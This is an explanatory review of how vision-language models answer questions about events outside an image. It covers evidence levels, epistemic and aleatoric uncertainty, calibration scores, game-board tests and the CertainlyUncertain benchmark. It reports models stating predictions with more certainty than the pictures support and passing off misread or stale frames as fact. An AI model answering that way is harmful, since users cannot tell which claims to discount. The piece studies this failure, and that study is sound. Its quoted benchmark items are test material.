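# Confident answers by vision-language models about events they have not seen

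## What it means to answer a question about something the picture does not show

A vision-language model (VLM), such as a chatbot that reads photographs, is a computer program that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. People mostly ask VLMs about things a picture shows, such as the breed of a dog or the total on a receipt. They can also ask about an unseen event, meaning something that lies outside the images, usually before or after them in time. The model will usually answer these questions too, often as flatly as it describes what the picture shows. Whether the answer is good depends on how closely the picture is related to it.

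In a frame from a film, a woman in a coat stands at the top of a staircase with a suitcase, and below her a man holds the front door half open. What happens next? The coat, suitcase and door make it likely that she leaves, but nothing in the frame helps predict what the two will say to each other first.

A photograph of a chessboard can show every piece but not the next move. If it is White's turn and a black pawn is attacking the white queen, the queen will very likely move away, since players seldom let a pawn take it. But the queen has perhaps three good squares to go to, and the photograph does not show which one the player prefers.

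The last frame comes from a camera behind a car's windscreen. The traffic light at the junction is green, the car in front has its left indicator on, and a parked lorry covers the mouth of the side street. The car in front will probably turn left. Nobody could tell from this picture whether a cyclist is about to come out from behind the lorry.

### From picture to sentence

A VLM handles all three questions by the same procedure. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design. The vision part of the model cuts the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and merges every block of four neighbouring patches into one visual token. A picture of 1,120 by 672 pixels becomes 960 visual tokens. The language model can process these in one stream with the text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From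 Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, explains that the language model then computes a probability for every possible next text token, picks one, appends it to the stream and repeats the process.

Suppose the reply to the film question is "The woman is holding a suitcase and will leave the house." The word "suitcase" got its high probability from the picture, while "leave" got it partly from the picture and partly from many texts in which people with suitcases leave. The same calculation produces both words, and neither the procedure nor the training marks the difference. The model of Shapourian and colleagues learns only from its errors on text tokens, and *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that this kind of objective gives a model no incentive to preserve the image content in its visual tokens.

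Researchers can detect part of the difference from outside the model by running it a second time without the picture and comparing the probabilities. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in *Not All Tokens See Equally*. On mathematics problems with diagrams, only a small minority of tokens depended strongly on the picture. In image captions, words for things in the picture depended on it more, on average, than words for things the model had made up. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) uses a noisy copy of the picture for the comparison and identifies a class of words that become more probable as the picture gets worse. *CRoPS* (2026) reports that removing the picture changes the model's predictions less and less as the answer goes on. This could particularly affect answers about the future, where a model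 may describe the scene first and then say what happens next.

The user sees none of these measurements, and they would not settle the matter, because a word can depend on the picture even when the picture is not enough to justify it. Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, tested this on pairs of pictures and questions, half of them unanswerable. They covered the object that the question was about and measured how far the model's probability for its original answer shifted. It shifted by 0.14 on average, against 0.03 when they covered an equally large area at random, so the model did use the object. But the size of the shift did not help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. The experiment covers a single older model, InstructBLIP, and questions made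 unanswerable by altered words or altered photographs, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots. The distinction does not depend on this experiment, though. In the film frame, "leave" may depend entirely on the suitcase, even though a suitcase does not prove that anyone leaves.

### How far the picture settles the question

The user needs to know the evidence level, which is how far the images settle the question. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced three levels in its benchmark of everyday videos. A question is answerable if the images show the answer, and the model should then answer definitely. It is guessable if the images do not show the answer but visible clues narrow it down. This warrants a hedged guess, in which the model names a likely outcome and says that it is uncertain. A question is unanswerable if nothing visible bears on it.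 This warrants abstention, in which the model declines to answer because the evidence does not settle the matter.

Two of their examples look alike but fall on different levels. In one clip, the person wearing the camera takes white glue sticks out of a bag, and the question is what the wearer will do next. The clip ends there, but a plugged-in glue gun lies on the floor beside a paper tube wrapped in twine, so loading the gun and gluing the twine to the tube are both good guesses. In the other, someone boils greens, and the question is for how long. Nothing in view favours one duration over another.

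A clue must be a concrete object, state or action that a second viewer could verify, and it must narrow the possible answers to a few. A guess based only on what is typical does not qualify. This standard is stricter than that of ordinary conversation, where any cook would say that greens take a few minutes, and the advice would be useful. But the rule separates what this video suggests from what is usually true, a distinction that may matter to a user. A reply can offer both, as long as it does not present what is usual as something the video shows.

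The level depends on the question, so questions about the same picture can have different levels. At the junction, "Will the car in front turn left?" is guessable, but "Where is its driver going?" is unanswerable. The level also depends on how specific the question is. "What happens next?" is so vague that an answer like "the game continues" would nearly always be right but never useful. Another factor is the horizon, which is how long after the last image the event happens. A lit indicator helps a lot in predicting the next three seconds but very little in predicting the next thirty.

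Better vision would not remove the problem. *VB* (2026), a benchmark on what can and cannot be seen in photographs, draws on Davis's point that many questions about images cannot be answered even with perfect vision, because the relevant facts are behind something, outside the frame, or not visual at all. Questions about what happens next also depend on facts outside the recorded time. Read strictly, most of them can only be answered by guessing. One exception is a chess position in which White's king is in check and White has only one legal move. The position and the rules then determine the next move, unless White resigns.

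Setting the three possible responses against the three levels gives nine cases, and only three of them are in order:

| Evidence level | Definite answer | Hedged guess | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | warranted | needless doubt | withholds what the picture shows |
| Guessable | more certainty than the clues support | warranted | throws the clues away |
| Unanswerable | certainty with nothing behind it | a guess without a clue | warranted |

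Someone who asks what happens next wants a prediction, so a model is not at fault for giving one. If it answered every such question by saying the future is unknown, it would be correct but unhelpful. The fault is expressing more certainty than the evidence supports, and an answer can have this fault even when it turns out to be right. Suppose the queen has three equally good squares to move to, and the model states as fact that it will go to one of them. The model will be right about one time in three, and when it is, the user learns to trust statements that are wrong about two times in three.

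A guess needs no "probably" when the listener knows it is a guess. If a friend pauses a film, asks what happens next and hears "she leaves him", the friend takes this as a guess because they know the other person has not seen the rest. A chatbot's user often does not know that about the model, and with a film it may not even be true, since the model's training text may have included the plot. An answer from memory may be well founded, but it is not based on the frame. The model also uses the same flat sentence for the suitcase, which anyone can check, and for the departure, which nobody can check yet. A user who cannot tell these two kinds of claim apart does not know which one to discount.

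### Missing footage and open outcomes

An answer can be uncertain because the viewer lacks information, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, or because the event itself is random, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. The standard introduction to the distinction is Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019). The usual example of aleatoric uncertainty is the toss of a fair coin. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no further context or training data would allow a better prediction than 50%.

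A useful test for pictures is whether more footage would reduce the uncertainty. Only footage up to the moment of the last frame counts, because footage of the event itself would settle the question. At the junction, a second camera on the far side of the lorry would show whether a cyclist is there, so that uncertainty is epistemic. If there is a cyclist who has seen the car and is wavering between stopping and going, no camera could show a decision the cyclist has not made yet. This part of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The question "Will a cyclist ride out?" involves both kinds.

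Some of the literature classifies such questions too quickly. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives tomorrow's temperature as an example of purely aleatoric uncertainty, although a forecaster with more weather stations does better than one with fewer. In *Certainly Uncertain*, a large set of image questions built around aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, Chandu, Li and colleagues (2025) classify questions about both the past and the future as aleatoric when the image cannot settle them. This seems wrong for the past. What the woman did just before she reached the top of the stairs has already happened, and two more seconds of film would show it. In describing the aleatoric category, they even mention not having access to all the relevant data, which is how they define epistemic uncertainty.

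Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric also depends on what the observer knows. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin in flight could predict the landing better than chance, so uncertainty that looked aleatoric would turn out to be epistemic. The distinction therefore holds only within a chosen way of modelling the event. *Position* (2025) shows that published definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict so much that the same learner counts as maximally uncertain under one and minimally uncertain under another. The distinction is still useful for deciding how to reply. When the uncertainty is epistemic, a good reply can name what is missing ("the lorry hides the side street"). When it is aleatoric, it is not timid to give a spread of likelihoods, because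 even an ideal viewer could offer nothing more.

### What "confident" refers to

Stated confidence is the certainty that a model expresses in the text the user sees, as a percentage or in words such as "probably". An answer without any hedge in effect states very high confidence.

Internal confidence is certainty that researchers measure from the model's workings instead of its text. They can use the token probabilities, as Kim and colleagues do by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Or they can train a small classifier on the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes on the way to each token. Token probabilities mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing, a known weakness. "She leaves" and "The woman walks out" split the probability between them although they mean the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations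 in large language models using semantic entropy*, address this by asking a model the same question several times, grouping the replies by meaning and measuring how widely the replies are spread across the groups.

A model's stated confidence can differ from its internal confidence. It may write "She will leave" without a hedge while its probabilities divide almost evenly between leaving and staying. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) reports a similar gap on simulated physics clips, where the models' internal states carry a signal that they should hold back but their text does not express it. Internal confidence measures how strongly a model favours its answer, which can be very strongly out of habit, so it is not a direct measure of the evidence either. In the InstructBLIP experiment, internal confidence was higher for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one only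 54% of the time.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Judging this takes many answers, because even a well-calibrated model should be wrong in about three out of ten such cases. Calibration doesn't guarantee skill. If half of all cars at a junction turn left, a model that gives every car a 50% chance of turning left is perfectly calibrated, even if it ignores their turn signals. This is one reason researchers also use scoring formulas that reward forecasts for distinguishing between cases.

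Finally, confabulation, the gravest of these faults, has several definitions. The US standards institute NIST, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), defines it as confidently stated content that is erroneous or false, and attributes it to the way language models work, by predicting the next token. Farquhar and colleagues require that a claim be both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Both definitions require falsehood, which fits poorly with unseen events. Suppose a model, shown the frame on the staircase, always answers flatly that the woman leaves. By NIST's definition, this is a confabulation only if the director had her stay, though the model had the same evidence either way. By the definition of Farquhar and colleagues, it is not a confabulation even if she stays, because the answer never varies.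 For questions of this kind, it is better to define confabulation as a definite answer to a question that the images cannot settle, whether or not the answer later proves true.

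## Predicting the next move in a game, and how such a prediction is scored

The rules of a game sometimes fix the true probability of what happens next. Nobody can calculate how likely the woman on the staircase was to leave, but if a photograph shows a backgammon board just before a roll, a researcher can count how many of the 36 possible rolls produce a given outcome. The researcher can then compare a VLM's stated confidence with the true probability as well as with the actual roll.

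### Dice, hidden cards and the opponent

A screenshot of a game can leave the next event uncertain because of chance, hidden information, or a choice the opponent has yet to make.

Chance is the easiest to handle. Counting the possible results gives the odds for a single roll of the dice. A whole game has too many possibilities to count, so players rely on engines, programs that estimate each side's chances from the position. *PureTD* (2026), which presents a new backgammon program, explains that modern engines predict the probability of a win and of each of the two kinds of win that score extra points.

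In poker, the opponent's cards are hidden but have already been dealt, so the uncertainty about them is epistemic. A program can deal the unseen cards at random many times and count the share of deals in which the player's hand wins. Poker players call this share the hand's equity. *Poker Arena* (2026), a benchmark for language models, compares the models' claims about their hands with equity computed this way. The simplest version of this calculation assumes that the opponent could hold any of the unseen cards, which becomes doubtful once the opponent has raised.

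The opponent's choice is the hardest, since no rule fixes how often a player prefers one good move to another. Chess engines do rate positions, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns), and *LLM CHESS* (2025), a text-only benchmark, uses a formula from the chess site Lichess to turn the rating into a chance of winning:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

The formula gives 59% for a one-pawn advantage and 75% for a three-pawn advantage. This helps predict who will win, although the formula ignores who is playing. It gives no probability for any particular move. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) avoided this problem by using programs as opponents, so they knew the exact probability of each action before the opponent took it.

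A single question can involve all three. Whether a poker player wins the hand depends on the next card, what the opponent holds and whether the opponent folds.

### One exposed piece in backgammon

In backgammon, a piece that stands alone can be "hit", which means that an enemy piece lands on it and it has to start its journey again. Suppose a screenshot shows a lone white piece six points away from a black one, with no blocked points between them and Black about to roll. Eleven of the 36 possible rolls contain a six. Four more add up to six, because five and one can be rolled in two ways and so can four and two. Double three and double two also work, because a double lets the player move that number up to four times. This makes 17 rolls, or 47.2%, the figure that *Probability*, a chapter on backgammon odds, gives for this distance. This is the chance that Black can hit, and the rest of the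 example assumes that Black always does.

The user uploads the screenshot and asks what will happen to the white piece. The chatbot replies that Black will hit it and, when the user asks how sure it is, says 90%.

The Brier score of such a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The chatbot scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if Black hits and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if Black misses. Since Black hits 47.2% of the time, the chatbot's expected score is 0.472 × 0.01 + 0.528 × 0.81 = 0.432. A forecaster who states the true probability, 0.472, has an expected score of 0.249.

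If p is the true probability and f the forecast, the general formula is:

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the dice, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term (f − p)² is the penalty for stating a probability other than p, here 0.428² = 0.183. It is zero only when f equals p, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a text-only test of stated confidence, uses the Brier score for that reason.

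One roll cannot show that the chatbot was too confident. If Black hits, which happens almost half the time, the chatbot scores 0.01 and the forecaster with the true odds scores 0.279, so the worse forecast looks better. A miss is weak evidence too, because an event with a true 90% chance still fails to happen one time in ten. Repeated trials reveal the overconfidence fairly quickly. If 90% were right, five or fewer hits in ten such positions would occur only about once in 600 tries, yet five is a typical result with these dice. Over 100 such positions, the chatbot would expect 90 hits, but Black would hit about 47 times, a gap of 43 percentage points.

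With dice, we don't have to wait for 100 rolls to know that 90% is wrong, because the count of 17 in 36 shows it before Black rolls.

### Calibration error and ranking

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the gap between confidence and frequency into a single number. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages these differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

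ECE = Σ (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share correct in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study of stated confidence in VLMs, uses ten bins to calculate expected calibration error (ECE). In the backgammon example, all the answers fall into the same bin, and the ECE is 0.428.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures whether the forecaster gives higher numbers to the cases that come true. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which Black hit has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which Black missed, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and a forecaster that gives the same number every time scores 0.5.

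To see what each score misses, suppose that half the screenshots show a piece six points away and the other half a piece twelve points away, which Black hits with only three rolls in 36. Three forecasters would get these scores in the long run:

| Forecaster | Says at six points | Says at twelve points | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the true odds | 47.2% | 8.3% | 0.163 | 0 | 0.74 |
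| States the overall average | 27.8% | 27.8% | 0.201 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Exaggerates both | 90% | 80% | 0.511 | 0.572 | 0.74 |

ECE gives a perfect score to the forecaster who never looks at the distance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, as *Last Step Matters* (2026) notes in a study of search agents, so it gives the exaggerator the same score as the expert. The Brier score ranks the three correctly, but a Brier score of 0.2 on its own could result from poor forecasting or from unpredictable dice. Even the expert gets an AUROC of only 0.74, the highest possible for these positions.

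Grouping answers into bins can hide errors. Black hits a piece five points away with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, or 41.7%, and a piece six points away with 17, or 47.2%. If a model swaps the two and says 48% for five points and 42% for six, both answers land in the bin from 40% to 50%, where the errors nearly cancel and leave a gap of 0.6 points. Small samples can also make accurate answers look wrong, because with only ten answers in a bin, even a forecaster who states the exact odds will show a gap of about 12 points on average.

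ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so *Blind Spots* (2026) reports overconfidence separately, as stated confidence minus the actual success rate, averaged over tasks. The paper asks language models to estimate their chance of success before they attempt command-line tasks. In the backgammon example, overconfidence is +43 points, while a model that said 10% would get −37.

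### Grading an answer that contains no number

Most users never ask for a percentage, so the grader has to decide how much certainty the model's words express. *Poker Arena* uses a fixed list, in which calling a hand "strong" counts as claiming 70% equity, "marginal" as 50% and "weak" as 30%. This method is consistent and easy to apply, but the result depends on the list. The expected Brier score for "Black will hit it" is 0.432 if the grader reads the sentence as 90% and 0.528 if the grader reads it as 100%.

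Another method judges confidence by an answer's wording instead of a numerical probability. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) counts how often strongly worded answers are wrong. This works for exam questions, which have a correct answer from the start. With dice, it would mark "Black will definitely hit it" as overconfident after the 19 rolls in 36 that miss and as fine after the 17 that hit, even though the chance of a hit was the same before every roll.

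The grader can avoid this by judging the answer against the odds rather than the roll. A text-only poker study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), uses a language model as judge and gives it the player's reasoning and the calculated equity. One of its rubrics runs from 0 for reasoning by feel ("I feel strong") to 2 for reasoning from sound principles of probability or game theory. This rubric grades the kind of argument, though, and a player can work out the pot odds correctly and still be too sure of winning. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of written chess commentary, measures factual errors relative to the number of decisive claims. This makes the comparison fairer to models that make many such claims, because commentary that avoids them is unlikely to contain errors.

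A human or model judge grading a prediction of the next move would need to know what the screenshot leaves open, and to grade the prediction's wording without seeing how the game continued. A judge who sees the outcome first will find it hard not to reward a lucky guess.

### Misreading the board

A wrong forecast can come from misreading the board rather than from overconfidence. Suppose that in backgammon a VLM misreads the black piece as seven points away when it is six. Only six of the 36 possible rolls hit from seven points away, so the model could do the arithmetic perfectly and answer 17%. If it overlooks a few blocked points, it may answer 47% when only 14 rolls hit and the right figure is 39%. Researchers therefore have to test how well a model reads the board before they can interpret its confidence.

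In early 2025, vision-language models were bad at reading game boards from pictures. *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (2025) had models copy out board positions from pictures, and the best score on chess was 0.554, by a Claude model. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) showed five models the starting position in chess with one piece removed or replaced, and asked how many pieces, or how many of one kind, were on the board. They were right about 30% of the time on average. The three that reason before answering did better than the two that do not, which stayed below 10%. A model that gives the usual number without counting will usually get such a question wrong, and nothing would lead it to hedge, since the usual number is nearly always right.

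Newer models read single frames much better. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on 20 Atari games. The models played the games and also answered multiple-choice questions about frames from ten of them, with each model answering every question five times. On questions about what a frame shows and where things are, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100%, GPT-5.4 91% and Claude Opus 4.6 between 61% and 65%.

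Questions about motion were harder. The models saw a series of frames with the times marked and had to say, for example, whether a target was moving left or right. No model scored above 74%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69% at low reasoning effort and 60% at high effort. Reading motion matters more for prediction than reading any still frame, because a ball's direction determines where it will be next. Fu and colleagues had also switched off a setting that makes the game respond to the controls at random, so in *Breakout*, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the frames and the rules largely determine where the ball goes next. In one of their examples, the model named a direction that contradicted the ball's actual path. The frames already showed the correct direction, so this error was not overconfidence about an uncertain future.

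Two more of their cases show how a misreading can turn into a prediction. In *Name This Game*, an underwater shooter, GPT-5.4 stated that no shark was visible and planned for one to appear, although a white shark was already on the screen. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a road, it described a blue car as still to the chicken's right after the car had passed to the left. Earlier frames in the same prompt showed the car on the right. Fu and colleagues retested such position errors, once with the full history and once with only the current frame. The error persisted in 39.3% of cases with the history and in 10.7% without it. These models sometimes reported old footage as the present, even though more footage can in principle reduce uncertainty.

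Researchers can also test how vision affects performance by giving models the same position as text. *BALROG* (2024), a suite of six game environments, found that models did worse when they received images as well. *SEAM* (2025) posed the same chess tasks in both forms and found that pictures mostly did not make up for the models' difficulties with chess notation. Models can still make mistakes about the board when given only text. In the *ChessQA* benchmark (2025), GPT-5 sometimes got a knight's position wrong or invented pieces.

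### Choosing a bad move

A model can read the board correctly and still play badly. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) separates errors of vision from errors of decision by having the VLM write two programs, one that extracts the state of the game from the frames and another that decides what to do. The graders can then run the second program on a perfect description of the game, so that errors of vision don't affect its score. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) gave models a written description of the board and a memory of earlier moves while they played, and found that the more useful aid varied by game. The description helped more in *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes, while the memory helped more in the number puzzle *2048*. *Where It Breaks* (2026) similarly divides the failures of a single Pac-Man agent into failures of perception, memory and decision.

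Scores on Fu and colleagues' questions about the best next action ranged from 48% to 94%. GPT-5.4 scored 94% at low reasoning effort but only 83% at high effort, so longer reasoning did not reliably help. In full play, programs trained on a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games that had such programs. Complete commercial games were harder still for the models of early 2025. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) had VLMs play ten games from the 1990s using the raw picture, and the best models completed 0.48% of the benchmark. They completed 1.6% in a version that paused the game while the model was working, so slowness explains only part of the failure.

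The picture itself is not what holds VLMs back in chess, because a program can choose a good move from a picture of the board without searching through future moves. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator on up to three million chess puzzles. It receives a picture of the board and returns the same picture with a move marked in colour. On new puzzles it marked the best move 56% of the time, compared with 5.5% for a random legal move. However, this program is not a VLM and answers no questions, and a puzzle has a best move, whereas an ordinary position may have several good ones.

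The same experiment contains a close parallel to unwarranted certainty. The generator produces its picture in steps, starting from noise. After the first step, several possible moves appear on top of each other, some more strongly marked than others. By the last step only one remains, and it is not always the one that was strongest at the start. The strongest mark after the first step was the best move 62.5% of the time, slightly more often than the move in the finished picture. The experiment cannot show whether something similar happens when a VLM writes a definite sentence.

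Most rankings of game-playing models are based on match results. *Game Arena* (2026), which covers chess, poker and the party game Werewolf, reports that GPT-5.2 won between 57% and 76% of its poker matches against each of the other models. A win rate combines everything that goes into playing well, and a player can win a hand while being wrong about the odds.

### Being too sure

Few studies have measured whether VLMs are overconfident when they judge a game from a picture. The closest is by Xuan and colleagues, who showed models chess problems, with the game given as either an image or a written list of moves, and asked for an answer and a confidence. GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.520 with images and 0.460 with text, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B had 0.724 and 0.534. All four values are worse than the backgammon chatbot's 0.428. The best-calibrated model, o3, had 0.162 and 0.106.

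ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but a value of 0.724 is very unlikely to come from underconfidence. The model would have to be right more than 72% of the time while reporting almost no confidence. The comparison between the two formats is more informative. For GPT-4.1, most of the error remains when a list of moves replaces the image, so misreading the image cannot be the main reason for it. The comparison is imperfect because a model given a list of moves still has to work out where the pieces stand and may make mistakes. The tests also used 2025 models and problems with a correct solution, which is different from predicting what a human player will do.

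The only evidence on hidden information comes from text-only tests. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) uses a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer the role of king to another piece, and whoever captures the piece with that role wins. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated how likely each enemy piece was to hold the role. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures in which it had given the captured piece a probability of at least 50%, but only one of those pieces held the role. Its Brier score for captures was 0.1445, whereas spreading the probability evenly over all the enemy's pieces would have scored a better 0.0203.

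The number overstates the problem somewhat. Captures are not a fair sample, because a piece that is easy to take is less likely to be the secret king. *ConfidenceBench* also ranks this model as the worst calibrated of the 15 it tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in four of eight such captures, too few to draw a conclusion. But Joshi found that no method he tried, including a purpose-built tracking program, reliably beat the even spread once the rules no longer revealed the king. The position held almost no evidence of which piece was the king, so any figure above 50% is hard to defend.

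One of Joshi's games shows how a win can hide a poor prediction. The model gave a 70% probability that the secret king was on one square, 20% that it was on another and 0% that it was on a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and that piece turned out to be the secret king, so a ranking by results counts the game as a win.

Xie and colleagues studied predictions of the opponent's choice, again in text only. In their repeated hide-and-seek game, each player picks one of two actions, and the seeker wins by picking the same one as the hider. Because the opponent is a program, they could score a forecast by its squared distance from the true probability. This is the (f − p)² of the backgammon example, without the noise of the dice. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.081 even when given a description of the opponent's type and settings, whereas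 always saying 50% would have given 0.059. After training on the true probabilities, the model reached 0.010, a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The score penalizes underconfidence as much as overconfidence, so saying 50% when the truth is 80% scores the same as the reverse. The experiment shows that a model can learn to forecast a choice as a probability. Its forecasts became much worse again when the description was missing and it had to infer how the opponent played from past rounds.

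Football provides a counterexample. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked seven language models, without showing them images, for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win in 104 matches. The averaged forecasts were roughly calibrated. They gave draws an average probability of 24.7%, and 27.9% of the matches ended in a draw. Averaging makes the models look better calibrated than they are individually, because one model's exaggeration can offset another's. Still, asking for three probabilities that add up to 100% leaves less room for a flat statement than asking "who will win?"

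Existing kinds of experiment could fill the gap for images. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a study of programming tasks, defines P(IS) as the probability that a model assigns to its own success over a whole sequence of steps. *Blind Spots* compares such estimates with how often the model succeeds over repeated attempts. Atari games would suit this method, since Fu and colleagues already pause the game at every decision and play each title ten times. They would only have to ask the model, before each sequence of moves, how likely it is to keep the ball in play. A second question, about which way the ball is moving, would show whether a model that gives itself a 95% chance and misses had misjudged its chances or misread the ball's direction.

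## Questions about the future of a still photograph

Outside games, nobody can usually calculate how likely the next event is, so researchers who test VLMs on ordinary photographs have mostly checked whether the model admits that it cannot know. Of the eight image benchmarks that Chandu and colleagues compare, only their own, CertainlyUncertain, has a class for questions about time. One of its questions, about a photograph of an aeroplane and barbed wire against grey clouds, is "Will the airplane encounter turbulence in its flight?" The answer that counts as correct is "I don't know".

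The work appeared as a preprint in July 2024 and at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The preprint's results are now out of date because they concern models from 2023 and early 2024. The test's method for determining what a model should have said matters more today, because every later test of this kind also needs such a method.

### Five ways of not knowing

The aeroplane photograph illustrates all five kinds of uncertainty in the set. Nobody can name the pilot without outside information (knowledge), the clouds are too hard to count (complexity), and the runway is out of view (extraneous). "Which engine is currently working?" has several possible answers (ambiguity). The turbulence question is temporal. Chandu and colleagues count knowledge, complexity and extraneous uncertainty as epistemic, and ambiguity and temporal uncertainty as aleatoric.

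The temporal class covers events before or after the photograph that a viewer cannot infer from it with absolute certainty. The published examples ask whether it will rain later in the day, whether a cat will get a sticker off its nose, and whether a dog will jump up and bark at a passer-by. Even if a photograph shows a glass falling towards a stone floor, a viewer cannot be absolutely certain that the glass will break, since someone might catch it. Taken literally, the definition makes "I don't know" the right answer to nearly every question about the future, however strong the clues are.

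### How GPT-4 wrote the questions

Chandu and colleagues generated the temporal questions by giving GPT-4 detailed, human-written captions of about 15,000 photographs, one at a time. In the prompt, they defined the temporal class, included two worked examples and asked for one unanswerable and one answerable question, as similar as possible. They told GPT-4 to avoid questions about exact times, places or thoughts, which would be hard to infer even for someone who saw what happened next. The test set has about 2,500 temporal questions of each kind, and the training set has about 9,600 of each.

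Both worked examples have problems. The first shows two riders performing a dressage routine on rearing horses. Its unanswerable question is "Are the two people riding the horses going to fall?" Its answerable question is "Has the race started?", and the answer given is yes, although dressage is not a race. In the second example, the unanswerable question is whether a clock on a shelf still works. This question is about the present, and a few seconds of video would probably answer it.

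Another drawback of working from captions is that the photograph may contain a clue that the caption left out. GPT-4 judged whether the caption left the question open, but the VLM sees the photograph. The preprint describes a manual check only for the extraneous test questions, and most of the unanswerable versions of those use pictures with an object edited out. One of the researchers threw out about 1,200 of 6,000. Picture editing can fail in ways that caption writing cannot, so this rate can't be applied to the temporal questions, but it shows that labels produced by a chain of models need checking.

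The wording of a question may also reveal whether it is answerable. All four unanswerable temporal questions shown from the finished set begin with "Will", while their answerable partners ask about the present, such as whether the aeroplane is ascending. A program could get all four right without the picture by answering "I don't know" to any question that starts with "Will". In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) showed this kind of leak in another benchmark, MM-UPD. They trained a small classifier on only the text of the questions and answer options, and it predicted with 90% accuracy which questions were answerable. They did not run this check on CertainlyUncertain, so how much tense reveals about answerability there is an open question.

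### What the models scored

A language model, Mistral-7B, graded the answers. On an unanswerable question only an abstention earned credit. On an answerable one, a correct answer earned full credit and a partly correct answer half. The scores for four of the models were:

| Model | Epistemic questions | Aleatoric questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 64.2% | 63.4% |
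| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 71.1% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4V | 78.6% | 61.3% |

Half of the questions are unanswerable, so a model that answers "I don't know" to everything would score about 50%. A model that never abstains would also score at most about 50%, even if it got every answerable question right. Against this baseline, 61.3% is a poor result for GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images. It answered only 100 questions per class, so its aleatoric score is based on 200 answers and has a margin of error of about seven points either way. That margin is too wide to rank it against Qwen-VL-Chat, but the 17-point gap between GPT-4V's two scores is too large to be chance.

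The aleatoric column averages temporal and ambiguous questions. Chandu and colleagues found the ambiguous ones harder, so the models did somewhat better on temporal questions than the average shows. They also found that larger models did little better than small ones on temporal questions, and suggest this may be because questions about the future don't vary much. Another possible reason is that larger models detect more of what is in a picture, which helps with questions about missing objects but not with questions about the future, such as what the weather will be tonight.

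### A score that rewards certainty

Accuracy ignores how sure the model was. Chandu and colleagues therefore showed each model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" together. They combined this form of internal confidence with the grade in a new measure, confidence-weighted accuracy:

score = grade × confidence, if the grade is above 0

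score = −confidence, if the grade is 0

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores +0.9, a half-right answer +0.45 and a wrong answer −0.9. In one example, Qwen-VL-Chat said that a mosaic of a velociraptor had 250,000 tiles, a number nobody could work out from the picture. Its confidence was 0.893, so it scored −0.893.

The penalty for a confident error is sensible, but the measure has a flaw that appears when we calculate its expected value. Leaving half marks aside, if the model's confidence is c and its answer has a chance p of being right, the expected score is:

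c × p − c × (1 − p) = c(2p − 1)

For any p above one half, this increases with c, so the best policy is to claim complete certainty, even when an honest confidence would be 0.6. For any p below one half, the best policy is to claim no confidence.

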